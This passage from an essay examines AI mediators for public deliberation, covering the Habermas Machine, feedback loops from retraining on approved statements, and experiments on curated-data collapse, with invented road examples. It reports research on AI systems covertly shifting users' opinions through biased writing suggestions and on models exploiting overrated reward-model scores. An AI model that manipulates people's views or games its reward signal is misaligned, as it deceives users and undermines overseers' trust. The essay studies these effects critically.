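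The model in this example has no tilt. The group locks in the random errors in its own early measurements, so another group with the same AI would end up somewhere else. If a tilt determined the outcome, separate groups would end up near the same point even if they started from different opinions. Running the same mediator with several publics that never communicate could therefore test whether a tilt or early errors determined the outcome. The parallel shifts in DeepMind's virtual citizens' assembly could come from a tilt, but good arguments could also explain them.

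The paper's second experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, play both 100 members of the public and an authority that the public consulted. The authority formed its view from the group's beliefs, but the public believed it was an expert. They discussed four claims from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was that the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Initial beliefs about that claim clustered at both ends of the scale and averaged near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was near 0.9. Beliefs about all four claims ended near 0.9 or 0.1.

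The prompts may have contributed to this result. They required the simulated public to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages moderate positions. They also required the authority to choose whichever of the group's existing beliefs best represented its own, so the model's leaning could determine which belief the authority broadcast. One model played every part, so the public may have agreed with the authority simply because they shared the same leaning.

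### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also looks for lock-in among real users, using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over a year. The researchers used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree. On their main measure, a set of messages is diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random tend to lie on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

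Over the year, diversity on this measure fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. If versions trained on more recent human data narrow what people talk about, the trend should bend downwards at those dates, whereas most other influences would change smoothly. The trend did bend downwards at all three dates (p < 0.05), but for one of them, other measures of diversity gave weaker or conflicting results.

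Another analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for time, language and other factors. Diversity fell with version updates on all six measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two.

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might answer some requests better and so attract different ones, with no change in anyone's beliefs. The newer versions may not have been trained on the site's conversations, so the researchers have to assume that those conversations resemble the actual training data. The study measures which concepts people mention, and someone can mention a concept without holding any particular opinion about it. Even if the feedback loop caused the narrowing, this would not show whether people had moved towards the models' leanings or towards a belief already common among users.

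The researchers propose randomised experiments to determine the cause. AI companies could run them on their own users, and outsiders could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

### Statements that people can reject

These results come mostly from settings where people have little chance to correct the AI. Participants in a deliberation can criticise and vote. This should remove the large distortions seen in the editing tests, such as a post that switches sides, but may not remove small ones. If scrutiny halved the pull of each edit in the earlier example, raising m from 0.8 to 0.9, the one-off bias would also halve, from 0.08 to 0.04. The long-run shift would fall by only about 40%, from 0.127 to 0.076, because conversation amplifies weaker edits by a larger factor.

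Choosing among several drafts may not help much either if the same model wrote them all and they lean the same way. But a group's vote rewards drafts that match its members' opinions, and nothing comparable rewarded LinkedIn's tool for doing so. The Habermas Machine sessions are also more direct evidence about mediators than any of the editing tests. Biased statements did not predict changes in belief in those sessions, although the results do not rule out a small effect.

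### Adding a mediator that retrains

The AI in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model also never learns from the people whose posts it edits. Combining their model with the small deliberation model shows what retraining would add. Suppose people talk until their opinions settle, and the developer then retrains the AI on the posts. The AI's new neutral point is 90% the average position of the posts and 10% the AI's original tilt of 0.80. The other numbers are the same as before.

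Conversation makes the training data less independent of the AI than they look. Each edit gives the AI's neutral point only 20% of the weight, but its weight in the average post reaches 45% by the time opinions settle, because the writers' own opinions already reflect earlier edits. A developer who judged the AI's influence from single edits would therefore underestimate how much the AI was learning from its own output.

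Even so, retraining weakens the tilt in this example. The public's average is 0.53 with the original AI, falls to 0.46 after the first retraining, and settles at 0.42, close to the starting opinion of 0.40. The posts still contain enough of the public's opinion to pull the neutral point most of the way back. An AI that never learns from its users does worse here, because nothing corrects its tilt.

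The outcome changes if people's starting opinions also move. If a tenth of each period's shift carries over into the next period's starting opinions, both the fixed and the retrained AI eventually bring the public to the model's original tilt of 0.80. The remaining distance halves about every 21 periods with the fixed AI and about every 134 with the retrained one.

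## The view that training on approval narrows the range of opinion

In the small model of the loop, every ratified statement is a compromise between the draft and what people think, so every opinion leaves some trace in the training data. A developer could instead train only on the drafts that people approved. If a position wins approval slightly less often than others, its share of the training data then shrinks slightly each round until the mediator stops producing it, even if just as many people still hold it. On this view, the loop can reproduce the public's average opinion accurately while losing the range of opinion around it.

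### Three statements about a road

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A mediator drafts statements about a proposed road, and each draft takes one of three positions: against (0), in favour on certain conditions (0.5) or in favour (1). At first it produces them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. Groups approve the conditional statement with probability 60% and each of the other two with probability 50%, and these probabilities never change. The developer trains the next mediator on approved drafts only, with enough data that chance plays no part. If p(x) is the share of drafts with position x, a(x) is the probability of approval and ā is the average approval of the current drafts, the next mediator's shares are

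p′(x) = p(x) · a(x)/ā

Groups approve 54 of the first 100 drafts. Of these, 24 (44%) are the conditional statement, and the other two statements account for 15 each. Each retraining multiplies the odds of the conditional statement by 1.2, because groups approve 60% of its drafts and 50% of the others.

| Retrainings | Against | Conditional | In favour | Drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
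| 1 | 27.8% | 44.4% | 27.8% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 62.4% | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 80.5% | 9.8% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 96.2% | 1.9% | 59.6% |

The average position stays at 0.5, so a developer who tracked only the average would not notice the narrowing. After 20 retrainings, fewer than 4% of drafts take a side, although half of all groups would still approve one that did. The retraining has raised approval by less than six points. If the developer had trained on every draft, approved or not, the shares would not have changed.

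Average approval rises in each round by the variance of a(x) across the current drafts, divided by ā. It stops rising only when the variance is zero, that is, when all the statements the mediator still produces are equally popular.

### Choosing among K samples

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and whose users' favourites end up in public datasets. In their model, a person sees K samples x₁, …, x_K from the current generator and picks one, with probability

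P(x_k is chosen) = exp(r(x_k)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

The reward r(x) measures how much people like x. The next generator learns only from the chosen samples, so

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

where Hₜ(x) is K times the average probability that x is chosen from a set containing it and K − 1 other samples. As K grows, Hₜ(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by its average, which is the update in the road example with exp(r) as the approval probability.

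The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(r), divided by its maximum. The average approaches that maximum, and the variance falls to zero. The generator ends up producing only its best-liked outputs, in their original proportions to one another. A small K slows this but does not prevent it. If people chose between two drafts about the road (K = 2), the odds of the conditional statement would grow by 9% or 10% per round instead of 20%.

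This process resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's ratings or rankings of a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce answers that score highly. Ferbach and colleagues showed that t rounds of choosing among very many samples give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. Each additional round therefore in effect lowers the penalty and lets the model move further from the original, even though no developer decided to lower it.

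Retained reference data can stop the collapse. If the training set contains λ chosen samples for each reference sample, the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = [1/(1 + λ)] p_ref(x) + [λ/(1 + λ)] pₜ(x)Hₜ(x)

On average, people still like the output more than the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference if chosen samples make up less than 1/K of the training set. In the road example, if a tenth of each training set has the original 30/40/30 mixture, the conditional statement settles at 72% and the other two at 14% each. If three tenths has that mixture, the conditional statement settles at 51%.

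The experiments used an image classifier in place of people. In each round the generator produced 50,000 small pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator was producing little else within ten rounds. In another run the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the picture showed. The mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others. When the researchers added two real pictures for every chosen one, the subjects stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose.

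The confidence result matters for mediators. DeepMind's researchers filtered training statements by quality rather than by agreement, which avoids the most direct form of selection. But if some positions are harder to express clearly in a paragraph, a filter for clear writing will gradually remove them too.

### Raters who disagree

Whether differences in raters' tastes preserve variety depends on how the developer combines their choices. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, added random variation to the reward that each candidate receives. Without reference data, the generator still collapses onto whatever has the highest average appeal. Very small differences in approval can also decide the outcome. If one statement won 55% approval and another 55.1%, the second would eventually replace the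 first, and a shift of 0.2 points in the first statement's favour would reverse the outcome.

Mixing in a fixed reference distribution makes the loop stable. Zhao and colleagues proved that when people choose among K drafts, retraining converges to a single distribution if the reference makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training set. That distribution changes only slightly if people's preferences change slightly. The reference must be more than half the data when people choose between two drafts, and about 94% when they choose among 16. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the road example settles with a much smaller share. The work is purely mathematical, with no raters of any kind. Random variation in the model is also independent from one candidate to the next, so the model cannot represent a bloc of people who consistently want something different.

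Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, modelled such blocs by having a fixed share of the selections follow one group's reward and the rest follow another's. Suppose 70% of people prefer statement A and 30% prefer B, and everyone approves their preferred statement 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the developer pools the approvals, A's approval rate is 66% and B's is 34%, so B's odds roughly halve each round until it disappears. If the first group's choices instead fill 70% of the training set and the second group's fill 30%, B settles at 25%, below 30% because each group sometimes picks the other's statement.

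Falahati and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, both groups' favourites survive in proportions close to the groups' shares, without any reference data. In the clearest case the result is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which raises each group's satisfaction to the power of its share and maximises the product. This is good evidence that narrowing comes from how developers count approval, and that they could count it differently.

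The proof assumes, however, that no third position becomes more common, and a mediator's job is to find one that does. If we add a statement C that both groups approve 60% of the time, the loop settles at 76% C, 24% A and no B under the same quotas. B disappears even though the minority still chooses 30% of the training set, because C gains from both groups' choices while the majority almost never picks B.

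The developer also selects among a model's outputs. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models an owner and a public who filter these outputs one after the other. It describes three outcomes: collapse onto a consensus, compromise on the lowest common denominator, and refinement led by the owner. Small differences between the owner's preferences and the public's can determine which one occurs. Anthropic's exercise had both stages, since its staff edited the public's rules before training a model on them.

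### Preferences that go round in a circle

Selection for approval may never settle. Suppose three equal groups rank a road, a tunnel and a bypass. The first group ranks them in that order, the second ranks them tunnel, bypass, road, and the third ranks them bypass, road, tunnel. Two thirds of people then prefer the road to the tunnel, two thirds prefer the tunnel to the bypass, and two thirds prefer the bypass to the road. Whichever option the mediator proposes most often, there is another that two thirds of people prefer.

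Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied cases like this for identity preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that learns directly from comparisons between pairs of answers. Three settings matter. The strength β says how far one round of training moves the model, λ is the share of compared answers that come from the latest model, and α says how closely the reference model follows the latest one. For a three-way cycle in which each option beats the next with probability ½ + a, starting from near-equal shares, the model keeps oscillating if

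α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

In the road example a is 1/6, so with α = 0.9 the oscillation starts when βλ exceeds about 4.5. With α = 1 it starts at any positive value of βλ. During the oscillation, the answer the public appears to favour depends on the round in which the developer stops.

If people's preferences form a consistent order, the same settings concentrate the model on the top answer. The reference model limits how far the changes can accumulate unless α = 1. If each update alone would multiply the top answer's odds by 1.2, the long-run multiplier is 1.2 for α = 0, 1.44 for α = 0.5 and 38 for α = 0.95.

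Chen and colleagues conclude that a more varied reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration, which seems to contradict the results on reference data. The results differ because their reference model sets a penalty, which can leave a position arbitrarily rare, while reference text in the training set guarantees a minimum. If reference text makes up a tenth of the data and 30% of it opposes the road, opposition never falls below 3% of drafts.

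The researchers took human scores of model answers from a public dataset called HelpSteer and built 5,042 tables of preferences among four answers. They then computed up to 3,000 rounds of updates for each table, without training a language model or collecting new human scores. Stronger settings produced more oscillation in the 118 cyclic tables and more concentration in the other 4,924. The cycles may be partly artificial, because the researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, perhaps accuracy for one pair and style for the next.

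### Reward models that stand in for people

If a mediator relies on a reward model, as the Habermas Machine does, training may favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where the scores rise while people's satisfaction stalls or falls. Developers often respond by collecting people's preferences on the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and repeating the process.

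Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gap between the predicted and the "true" reward shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after three, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried. It helped most to train the reward model on the preference data from all rounds and to restart from the original language model each time. When they continued from the latest model instead, its output became less varied and it could not recover from early mistakes.

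Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the language model's answers become the reward model's next training data, but standard methods ignore this when they adjust the language model. The language model can then learn to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce the error. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want.

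Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, corrects for the effect an answer will have on the reward model. It lowers the scores of answers that the reward model currently overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates. A practical version estimates the error by comparing two successive reward models. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, over 500 rounds. A frozen copy of a Llama model supplied the preferences, and another language model judged the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, a version that could consult the simulated rater while choosing answers beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, and the practical version did so in 55%. Almost half of the practical version's comparisons were ties. The researchers describe these experiments as a proof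 of concept.

Neither study measured the range of opinion in the answers. Both assume that people's true preferences stay fixed while the model changes, so the reward model can be corrected against them. If drafts change what people want, new ratings partly measure the effect of the old drafts.

### Approval that follows the drafts

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that users' preferences are fixed. Its simulated users choose among K samples, and after each round their preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output. If the model trains only on the chosen samples, any single output can take over if it starts with a large enough share and preferences already lean towards it. If the training data also includes enough reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting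 point.

The effect is easy to reproduce in the road example. Suppose people start out liking all three statements equally but come to like what they see often, so that approval of a statement is 50% plus a fifth of its current share. Whichever statement starts with the largest share, even 34% against 33% and 33%, eventually replaces the others. By the end, groups approve 70% of drafts, more than in the original example, but their approval is no evidence of what they wanted at the start.

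*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) proposes a broader theory that includes people's own thinking in the loop. It links human cognitive capacity, data quality and model capability in three equations, and describes a threshold of reliance on AI beyond which all three decline towards a low-diversity state. Wu, Kang and colleagues call their model minimal and conceptual, and chose its parameters for illustration. With the linear relations used in their simulation, however, the equations do not produce a sharp threshold. They have one stable equilibrium at every positive level of reliance, and it shifts smoothly as reliance grows.

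### When convergence is the purpose

Defenders of consensus can reply that such a process is meant to narrow opinion. The council must either build the road or not, and a group that arrives with three positions and leaves with one that most members accept has succeeded. If 60% of groups approve the conditional statement and 50% approve the others, a mediator that offers the conditional statement more often serves them better.

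This is a sound defence of a group's decision to ratify a single text. It also applies to a mediator that learns from those texts, but only if the mediator has not influenced what people approve of. If people approve more of statements they have seen more often, convergence shows which statement was more common at the start. A developer could check for this by asking people who have never used the mediator to rate both its current drafts and statements it no longer produces. If they rate the discarded statements as highly as the current ones, the training loop has not found a consensus.

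The defence also requires a record of dissent. A mediator that reads each group's opinions can keep producing statements against the road for groups that oppose it, but this does little for a position that is in the minority almost everywhere. If 20% of the public opposes the road and the organisers form groups of five at random, opponents are a majority in only 6% of groups. A training set containing only the majority's text from each group would cut the share opposing the road from 20% to 6% before any retraining. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, which helps if the final text states their objection rather than just softening the majority's view.

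Training on participants' original opinions and critiques as well as the ratified text would keep their dissent in the training data. Developers would have to update this data regularly, because a fixed collection would keep the drafts close to the opinions people held when it was collected, even after the public had changed its mind for good reasons.

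## The view that there is no prior public opinion to return to

The claim that a mediator has distorted public opinion assumes that an opinion existed before the mediator wrote anything. On many questions there may have been none. Tessler and colleagues (2026) give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s people objected that the rules might treat some patients unfairly, and experts, patients and advocates went through many rounds of public consultation, which led to an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Hardly anyone can have arrived with an opinion on the right weights, and the consultation would have been pointless if it had changed no one's mind.

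If such cases are typical, then whether the loop returns to what the public thinks is a badly posed question. If people form an opinion only when asked, and deliberation is supposed to change that opinion, then a gap between the ratified statement and earlier opinion is not in itself a fault.

### Answers made up on the spot

Survey researchers have long known that many people give different answers to the same question at different times, and that trivial changes to a questionnaire can change the answers. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have no opinion as specific as a typical survey question, rather than a true opinion that surveys measure with error. They assumed that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment, and showed that many known patterns in survey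 answers fit these assumptions.

An invented example shows why a prior opinion is hard to identify. A woman has four favourable and six unfavourable thoughts about a proposed road, and she answers a pollster from whichever comes to mind first. If each is equally likely to do so, she supports the road with probability 40%. A pollster who asks her twice, some months apart, will get different answers 48% of the time, even though her thoughts haven't changed. Suppose the question mentions traffic jams, which makes each favourable thought twice as likely to come to mind as each unfavourable one. The probability of support rises to 8/14, or 57%. If the whole public is like her, a pollster who doesn't mention traffic jams and one who does will both be correct in reporting 40% and 57% support respectively.

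A mediator's draft can affect people's answers in the same way as the wording of a question. If a draft about a proposed road begins with traffic jams, more people will approve of the road. A survey straight after the session will record a change of opinion, though people may only have had different things in mind.

Still, the woman had her ten thoughts before anyone asked, and they limit how much a question can change her answer. If nine of the ten were unfavourable, the two wordings would give 10% and 18% support, and a question could produce majority support only by making the one favourable thought more than nine times as likely to come to mind as each of the others. A mediator that reported strong support from a public with these mostly unfavourable thoughts would be misreporting it. So the theory replaces a single prior opinion with a stock of considerations. It is also a claim about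 most people on most issues. Someone whose house stands on the route probably has a settled opinion of the road, and the older idea of a prior opinion works well enough for her.

### Representatives who help to form a public

Elected representatives raise a similar problem. Political scientists usually expect a democratic government to respond to its citizens' preferences, but they find that those preferences depend on context. If politicians supply part of that context, a government that follows public opinion may be responding to preferences it helped to shape. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, calls this conflict between expectations and findings the "dilemma of democratic competence". She attributes it to scholars' expectations of democracy, not to a deficiency in mass politics. In her "mobilization" conception, representatives help to form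 the groups they represent.

Suppose some commuters dislike the road because of its tolls, some residents because of the noise, and some birdwatchers because of a marsh. They have no common position until a candidate campaigns on behalf of everyone the planners ignored. Her campaign makes them a constituency with a shared demand, so it makes little sense to ask whether she accurately reported the constituency's earlier opinion. Disch judges representation by its reflexivity, roughly, whether the political system as a whole lets people examine and challenge how others represent them.

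The Habermas Machine's statements fit this description fairly well. Many are written in the first person plural ("We believe that...") and go to people who have never communicated with one another, so the "we" they describe hardly exists until those people receive the text.

### Compasses and fixed markers

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) apply this line of thought to AI summaries of what a public wants. They hold that the collective will is indeterminate, so no procedure could reveal it in a pure form. For example, people may vote one way in secret and another in public. Secrecy protects them from pressure, while openness makes them answer for their choice, and it is unclear which vote expresses what they really want.

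The paper concludes that people should treat an AI summary as a compass, which suggests directions, and not as a "geodetic marker", a fixed point from which surveyors measure. A summary can help people notice overlooked agreement or reconsider their views in light of others', but it should not settle a decision. One reason is that voters can see how an election counts their votes, whereas nobody can see exactly how a language model weighs a thousand paragraphs. A model also can't be held responsible for a bad summary as an official can. And if people came to believe that a system could identify their collective wishes better than they could, a government could dismiss its opponents in the name of a will they supposedly shared.

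Even if there is no prior public opinion to return to, a summary can still be faulty. Revel and Pénigaud require a "reasonable representation" to respond to independent signals and to real changes in people's preferences, and to remain open to correction. The small model can show whether a loop meets the first requirement. With a draft influence of 0.8 and a training weight of 0.9, a rise of 0.20 in the opinion that people bring to the sessions eventually raises the drafts by 0.13. If the draft influence is 1, the drafts do not move, however much people's own reasons change. One can detect this failure without knowing what the correct summary would be.

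Retraining also makes it harder for a summary to remain advisory. A statement that enters the training data affects what the next mediator drafts for people who never saw that statement. They can reject the new drafts, but they usually will not know that an earlier group's approval influenced them. The compass argument supports publishing a summary as a contribution to debate, but not training a mediator on it.

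### Who forms the opinion

Some critics of the Habermas Machine accept that people form their opinions during deliberation but object to a machine's part in it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that this leaves out the friction between people, through which they come to understand one another's values. DeepMind's study measured agreement but, he points out, not whether participants came to trust or respect those they disagreed with.

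Sætra also worries about the finding that participants thought the machine's statements were less biased than human ones. If people regard a text as neutral, they may examine it less closely. In the small model, a reputation for neutrality would raise the draft influence, so a mediator could gain power over the result by appearing neutral. He suggests that people might judge the same statement differently depending on whether they think a machine or a person wrote it. Researchers could easily test this by changing the label on the text.

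Palomo Hernández makes the more basic objection that deliberation should give people room to work out what they ought to want, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and looks for the text with the most support. Participants exchange no arguments with their peers, so when they do change their minds, he attributes the change to "the machine's imposition of a potential agreement".

The experiments support part of this, since groups without a mediator did not converge. But "imposition" is too strong, because human mediators produced about as much agreement, and participants could criticise the drafts and vote on them. Participants also encountered each other's arguments through the drafts, though in the mediator's words. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that he examined only the published design, not the machine in use.

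His point about the agenda is harder to answer. A language model generated the questions for deliberation from the designers' seed questions, one of which was whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations". The word "further" can suggest that these taxes have already risen a lot. The list of seed questions included horoscopes, but he says it lacked questions on regulating large technology companies. A model that generates questions from examples of divisive issues will also tend to produce questions about issues that have divided people before. It is unlikely to produce one about something on which everyone appears to agree, even if that agreement should be re-examined. He concedes that the questions are not strictly part of the machine, and that participants could choose their own.

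### The designers' reply

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the machine, grant that a fully digital process may produce less trust and empathy than a meeting in person. They think how much this matters depends on the purpose. Trust may be the main aim in resolving a conflict, while a political or business group may mostly need to agree on a text. People may also write more frankly in private, where nobody else can judge them. And a meeting in person disadvantages everyone affected by the decision who could not get a seat.

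To answer the charge of imposition, they cite surveys taken after the sessions. Participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often reported learning about other people's views. This is good evidence against coercion but weaker evidence against influence, because a question can influence people without making them feel pressured, as it would have with the woman who answered a question about traffic jams.

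They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, and say that the system is not meant to produce binding policy by itself. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it covers whatever people accept for the sake of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. This still more modest definition answers the complaint that the machine claims to have found the group's true will, but it weakens the case for training on ratified statements. A participant may accept a statement to let the discussion move on, and a developer who treats her acceptance as a record of her values has misread it.

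The right to reject a proposal is also less useful if every alternative comes from the same source. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine prevented exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make its candidate statements varied or representative. They recommend that future systems offer a wider range. They leave open who should train and deploy such a system, which is the question the critics care about most.

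### Three baselines

Suppose that a public considers the road under four conditions, with the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Support for the road |
|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 40% |
| After deliberation without AI | 47% |
| After deliberation with mediator A | 46% |
| After deliberation with mediator B | 60% |

Mediator A moved the public 6 points from the 40% measured before deliberation, and mediator B moved it 20, but conversation without any AI also moved it 7. If distance from 40% made a process unfaithful, that conversation would be unfaithful too, and the most faithful mediator would be one that had no effect. The 40% figure is also not very solid, since the question about traffic jams would have given 57%. The view that opinion is constructed is therefore right to reject opinion before deliberation as a standard of faithfulness. An organiser should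 still record it, because without it nobody could tell that the public had moved, and on issues where people hold settled opinions a move of 20 points would need explaining.

Opinion after deliberation without AI is a different kind of baseline because it allows for people changing their minds. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to measure it. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups and answers again. The second set of answers estimates what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity. Compared with this baseline, mediator A had no unusual effect, while mediator B added 13 points.

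This comparison is compatible with both Zaller and Feldman's theory and Disch's, since both of its figures describe opinions that people formed in the process. But deliberation without AI isn't neutral either. Revel and Pénigaud observe that the organisers of citizens' assemblies choose the experts and set the pace, and that members may come to agree partly out of conformism. So the 13-point gap shows that mediator B made a difference, but one would have to read the drafts to know whether it did so by raising a good argument that the other groups missed. Comparing how much agreement two processes produce isn't enough either, because two groups can agree equally well on opposite rules.

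Measuring how much outcomes vary across mediators does not require any assumption about what the public thought before, or would have thought otherwise. Suppose the organisers randomly assign people to the two mediators, and participants find both equally clear and fair, but one group approves the road and the other rejects it. If the gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce, the choice of mediator decided whether the road had a majority.

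In the small model, the mediator has the most power over a public with no prior opinion, even though there is then no opinion for the result to override. With two mediators whose tilts are 0.3 and 0.8, and a training weight of 0.9, the statements people finally ratify are 0.01 apart if people move only a fifth of the way to a draft, and 0.14 apart if they move four-fifths of the way. If people have no attachment to any view of their own and approve whatever they read, the gap is 0.50, the whole difference between the tilts.

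Two mediators can also disagree without either being biased. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, seven voters rank three options. Four prefer a to b to c, two prefer b to c to a, and one prefers c to b to a. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, b beats a by 9 points to 8. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose a, because a majority of four prefers it to each of the others. A mediator designed to protect whoever is least satisfied would choose b, which is nobody's last choice. Both designs are defensible, and a developer who trained on the winning statements would teach one mediator to favour a and the other b.

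Rules that favour agreement across political camps can also select a statement with less overall support. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve another. If the parties are equal in size, the first statement has 45% support and the second 32.5%. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, would rank the second higher because its support in the less favourable party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first.

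Participants' approval may not be enough to decide which mediator to use. In 2023 Sara Fish and colleagues tested Generative Social Choice, a system that writes a set of statements to represent the different opinions in a group. According to Revel and Pénigaud, participants liked its statements about as much as those produced by simply prompting a language model. If people like the output of two quite different methods about equally, their approval is no reason to call one output the public's opinion and the other a distortion.

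Someone who thinks the collective will is indeterminate can reply that every procedure must pick one of several reasonable results. Electoral systems do this too, and few people consider elections fraudulent because of it. That is a fair reply to anyone who says that mediator B's result is wrong. But a legislature normally fixes the electoral system in advance, and voters can learn how it works, whereas a developer can choose a mediator, or retrain it between two rounds, without asking the people whose opinions it will help to form. Human facilitators also differ from one another, but a large process needs many of them, so their individual leanings partly cancel out, which can't happen when a single model drafts for a whole country.

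Comparing the mediators would not reveal a bias they shared. If A and B had the same bias, both might have led the public to 60%, and their agreement would have looked reassuring. This is a realistic worry, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar editing biases in models from different families. Only a comparison with the groups that deliberated without AI, at 47%, would have revealed the bias.

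## How far AI drafts move people, and whether the change lasts

The four views differ largely over the values of two numbers, the draft influence ε and the carry-over δ. In the small model, the mediator's tilt affects the outcome more when these numbers are larger. The experiments in this section had other purposes, but their results narrow the plausible range of both numbers.

### What people approve and what they believe

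Suppose a woman who opposes a road reads a draft that supports it on condition that residents pay no toll. She approves the draft because she expects no better outcome. An experimenter could record the text she approved, her answer to a survey ten minutes later, and her answer to the same survey the following year. Both survey answers might show that she still opposes the road, even though the text she approved supports it.

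In the small model, ε describes the approved text, because the developer trains on that text whether or not the person who approved it believes it. Carry-over depends on what she thinks when the next round begins. Most experiments report a survey taken straight after the session, which measures neither quantity directly. Some measure only text. The biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in edited posts, for example, were changes in wording, and the writers' opinions may not have changed.

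### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were about twice as likely as those writing alone to write a paragraph favouring that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased. The team found similar results when they repeated the experiment with another topic, but did not yet know how long the effect lasted.

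Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in 2026 with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them by pressing a key. This group's opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided.

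To convert this shift into a value of ε, we need to know how far people were from the assistant's position. Suppose the suggestions argued for 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A half-point shift is then a quarter of the distance if unaided writers averaged 3, and half the distance if they averaged 4.

About 30% of the people who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted, so a developer who looked only for copied phrases would miss some of the influence. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which shifted opinions less than the live suggestions did. This is encouraging for mediators, because reading a finished draft is more like reading the list. Participants who then write a critique of the draft fall in between, since they compose their own text but start from the AI's.

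In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them, which is a reason to give little weight to surveys in which users say they felt no pressure from a mediator.

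*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with such assistants, suggests one reason for the effect. It describes people shifting from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on whatever the AI presents. If people answer from the considerations that come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman proposed, an assistant can change their answers by supplying considerations. Participants in the Habermas Machine sessions wrote their opinions before they saw any draft, so they had at least searched their own memories. Writing first probably lowers ε, though none of these experiments tested this.

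### Persuasion as an upper range

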